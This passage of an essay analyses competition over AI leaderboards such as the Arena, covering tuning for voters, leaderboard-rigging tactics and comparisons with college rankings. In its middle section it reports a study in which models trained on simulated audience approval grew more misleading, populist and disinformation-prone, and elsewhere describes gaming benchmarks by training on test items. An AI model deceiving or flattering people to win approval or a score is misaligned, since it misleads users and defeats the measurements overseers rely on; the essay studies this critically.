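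If the developer of the weaker model tunes it just enough to get ahead, the stronger model's developer responds by tuning too. The first developer then stops to save money, so the second can also stop, which gives the first a reason to start again. If the competition does settle, neither developer tunes and the models are ranked in the right order. The quick changes of lead in November 2024 look a little like this cycle, although the companies may also have had better models.

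Overtaking a rival is easiest when scores are close, and the Arena's scores have moved closer together. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, while the gap between the leader and the 50th shrank by 66%. A 4-point lead like Gemini 4 Carbon's probably takes very little tuning to overturn.

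Luck can make the race less intense, because extra effort then has less effect on who wins. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models two equal labs competing on one test. A stable outcome exists only if chance plays a large enough part relative to the prize. In that outcome, both labs make the same effort, so neither gains an advantage from it.

The risk of getting caught can also deter companies from gaming a benchmark. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces English and French language models, includes a theoretical model of developers who can train on test questions but may be found out. In that model, either nobody does it or everybody does it to the same extent, depending on what developers stand to gain and lose. This deterrent hardly applies to the Arena, whose rules allow companies to tune for voters.

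All of this is theory, with no direct evidence that a company tuned for the Arena against its own judgement. Anthropic seems to have accepted a lower rank in 2024, though first place on the text list may have mattered less to a company so popular with programmers. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) allows for such differences. In its model, the damage depends on how informative the measure is about the real goal and how much the competitors care about that goal for its own sake.

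A whole industry can also lose variety. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue in *Position* that when one way of selecting ideas dominates a field, ideas that don't fit it cannot survive. That loss is hard to measure because nobody can count the models that companies never built.

### Models that learn to win approval

Competition for approval could also make models less honest. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to competition that leaves everyone worse off. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay truthful.

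For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou used 1,024 each of products, candidates and stories for training, and the same number of new ones for testing.

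The trained models won 50% to 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The "before and after" figures below are for the method with comments. The averages cover both models and both methods, first for the original audience and then for an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income.

| Behaviour | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after | Average change, biographies | Average change, demographic facts |
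|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% | +71% | +9% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% | +22% | −6% |

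The models got worse in nine of the ten before-and-after comparisons. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. But most of the changes are small in absolute terms. Llama's misrepresentation rose by 14%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The paper's abstract pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales figure comes from the other training method, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

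The results also depend on the audience. Misrepresentation and populism rose on average with both audiences, but the average increases in campaign disinformation and unsafe encouragement disappeared with the second. Simulated customers also can't buy the watch case and find out what it is made of.

El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real readers. But these people chose between descriptions and didn't have to use a product they had bought, and El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented details.

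The experiment involved less competition than the title implies, because during training each model competed only against another of its own drafts. The study shows what training for approval can do to a model. Rivalry between companies would explain why they keep training that way after they notice the harm.

### What rankings did to American colleges

U.S. News & World Report has ranked American colleges since 1983. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, found that moving up one place brought a college about 1% more applications. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, the ranking had no effect on applications, even though readers had the information to work out the order.

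If readers of AI news behave like college applicants, most will respond to a model's single rank on the Arena and ignore the rank spread beside it.

A lower rank also cost colleges money. In *The Impact of U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (1999), Monks and Ehrenberg found that when a selective private college fell in the ranking, it had to admit a larger share of its applicants, a smaller share of the admitted students enrolled, and the new students had lower test scores. The colleges kept their advertised prices but in effect discounted them with more generous grants. Nobody has isolated a similar effect for the Arena.

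Colleges changed their behaviour to protect their rank. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) describes law schools that moved students with low test scores into part-time programmes, because the U.S. News ranking counted only full-time students. U.S. News later began counting part-time students too.

Some colleges also reported wrong figures. In 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, questioned the data behind the university's second-place ranking. Columbia had reported that 83% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, and later put the figure at 57%. Columbia fell to 18th. Several leading law schools stopped cooperating with the ranking that year, but U.S. News kept ranking them using public data, so they still had to compete.

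The Arena is better protected against false figures than college rankings are, because it collects the votes itself. Its ranks should also matter less to customers, because someone who picks the wrong chatbot can try another the same afternoon, while a student chooses a college once, at great expense.

### Where the pressure goes after a correction

Style control, the Arena's correction for length and formatting, works like the corrected ranking in the illustration. On the main list, it removes much of the pressure to tune models for length and formatting, because companies gain less from doing so. Companies can still compete on anything else that pleases voters. A confident invention like the silicone watch case, for example, would keep all the votes it won.

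Other corrections deal with luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes lowering top scores by the amount that chance is likely to have added, and advises developers to claim first place only if their lead is larger than that amount. Adding test tasks also reduces the expected overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for companies that enter several near-identical models in the hope that one gets lucky. Each company would have to rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two copies and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1500 and the second 1510, both get 1500, so the second copy brings no extra chance of a high score. The rule addresses chance differences between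 models, so it would do little about a model that voters actually prefer for its manner.

A model's rank also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model usually raised another model by one to seven places, and in one case from 19th to fourth. Ten identical entries would be conspicuous on the real site, but the result means that a company could affect its model's rank without changing the model itself.

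The Arena's 2025 rule changes stopped companies from doing what Meta did with Llama 4, but they can still release whichever version voters like best. The tuning now goes into models that people can use, and whether that helps or harms them depends on how well voters chose.

Chen and colleagues suggest a more radical correction, in which the organiser gives every model the same extra training for a test before scoring it. They tried this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the common training, a developer could have changed the ranking with 18 further training steps. After 3,000 steps of common training, it would have taken at least 384,668 more. That figure is extrapolated from fitted curves far beyond the data, so only its rough size is meaningful.

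This would be hard to do on the Arena. Companies would have to let the organisers train their private models, and visitors would then vote on models that nobody sells.

Rival rankings can weaken the race by dividing the prize. In the illustration, suppose five lists each offer a prize of 2 instead of one list offering 10. Tuning for one list would cost a company 2 and add at most 1 to its expected prize, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. But if the same tuning worked on all five lists, it would add 5 and the race would resume. Several lists based on quick votes by similar people therefore offer little protection against the race, while a list based on checks of facts or finished work offers more.

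More lists also create more first places to win. Hays and colleagues assume that companies want to lead particular groups, such as downloadable or cheap models, because they often enter models with no chance of coming first overall. Google replaced one publicized number with another when it switched from citing the Arena to citing the Artificial Analysis index. An index that combines several tests may be harder to game, though. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each test as a voter in an election and calculates the smallest share of tests a developer would have to train on to put its model first. If that share is large, the training may cost more than first place is worth.

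Fixed tests face the same pressure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted programming test. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Because OpenAI picked problems that the model kept failing, the share of flawed problems in the whole test is probably lower.

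Buyers who test models on their own work put the least pressure on developers to chase a score. If a law firm tries five models on its own contracts and keeps those contracts private, developers can improve their results only by getting better at that work. The results can differ from the public ranking. In his talk, Heiner cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose preferred models didn't match the Arena's order.

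But private tests take time and expertise, and one firm's results don't help other firms. People who can't run their own tests will keep relying on public lists. In the illustration, the companies would stop tuning only if enough buyers ignored the rank to bring the value of first place from 10 to below 4.

### The case for competing over votes

The illustration leaves out the people who use the models. The two companies spend a total of 4 on tuning and neither gains an advantage over the other, but if the tuning makes both models more helpful, users may gain more than 4. The race would then hurt the companies but benefit everyone else, as price competition often does.

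Votes also have advantages as a target. Hays and colleagues point out that people cast them while using the models for their own purposes, so votes can pick up qualities that a fixed test would miss. Even Singh and colleagues, the Arena's most thorough critics, say that it filled a serious gap. Multiple-choice tests no longer reflected what people did with chatbots. The Arena's visitors bring new questions every day, so developers can't memorise all the answers in advance, although some prompts are repeated.

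There is some evidence that competition has made models better without making them all alike. Raman and colleagues studied 106 changes of flagship model by 12 developers, across eight categories of prompt. Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. For every 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next flagship gained about 4.8 points more in that category.

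Some differences between developers' models lasted, though they narrowed later in the period. Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions and handling long prompts. OpenAI and Google have both advertised their Arena ranks, yet pursuing first place doesn't seem to have given their models the same strengths.

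Most of this evidence comes from the Arena's own scores. If a company catches up in creative writing there, its model may write better or may have learned what the Arena's voters like. The scores would look the same either way. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused the changes.

They also looked at OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use models from many companies. Between January 2025 and August 2026, usage there spread across more model developers. The effective number of model developers, which gives more weight to those with more traffic, grew 2.7-fold. Models within 150 points of the Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic.

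These customers could leave a model that disappointed them, so their choices are better evidence of usefulness than votes. Those choices suggest that buyers had more good models to choose from, and that models with high Arena scores are often ones people will use for real work. But 150 points covers far more than the top few places, so the figures are weak evidence of whether ranking first rather than tenth makes a model more useful.
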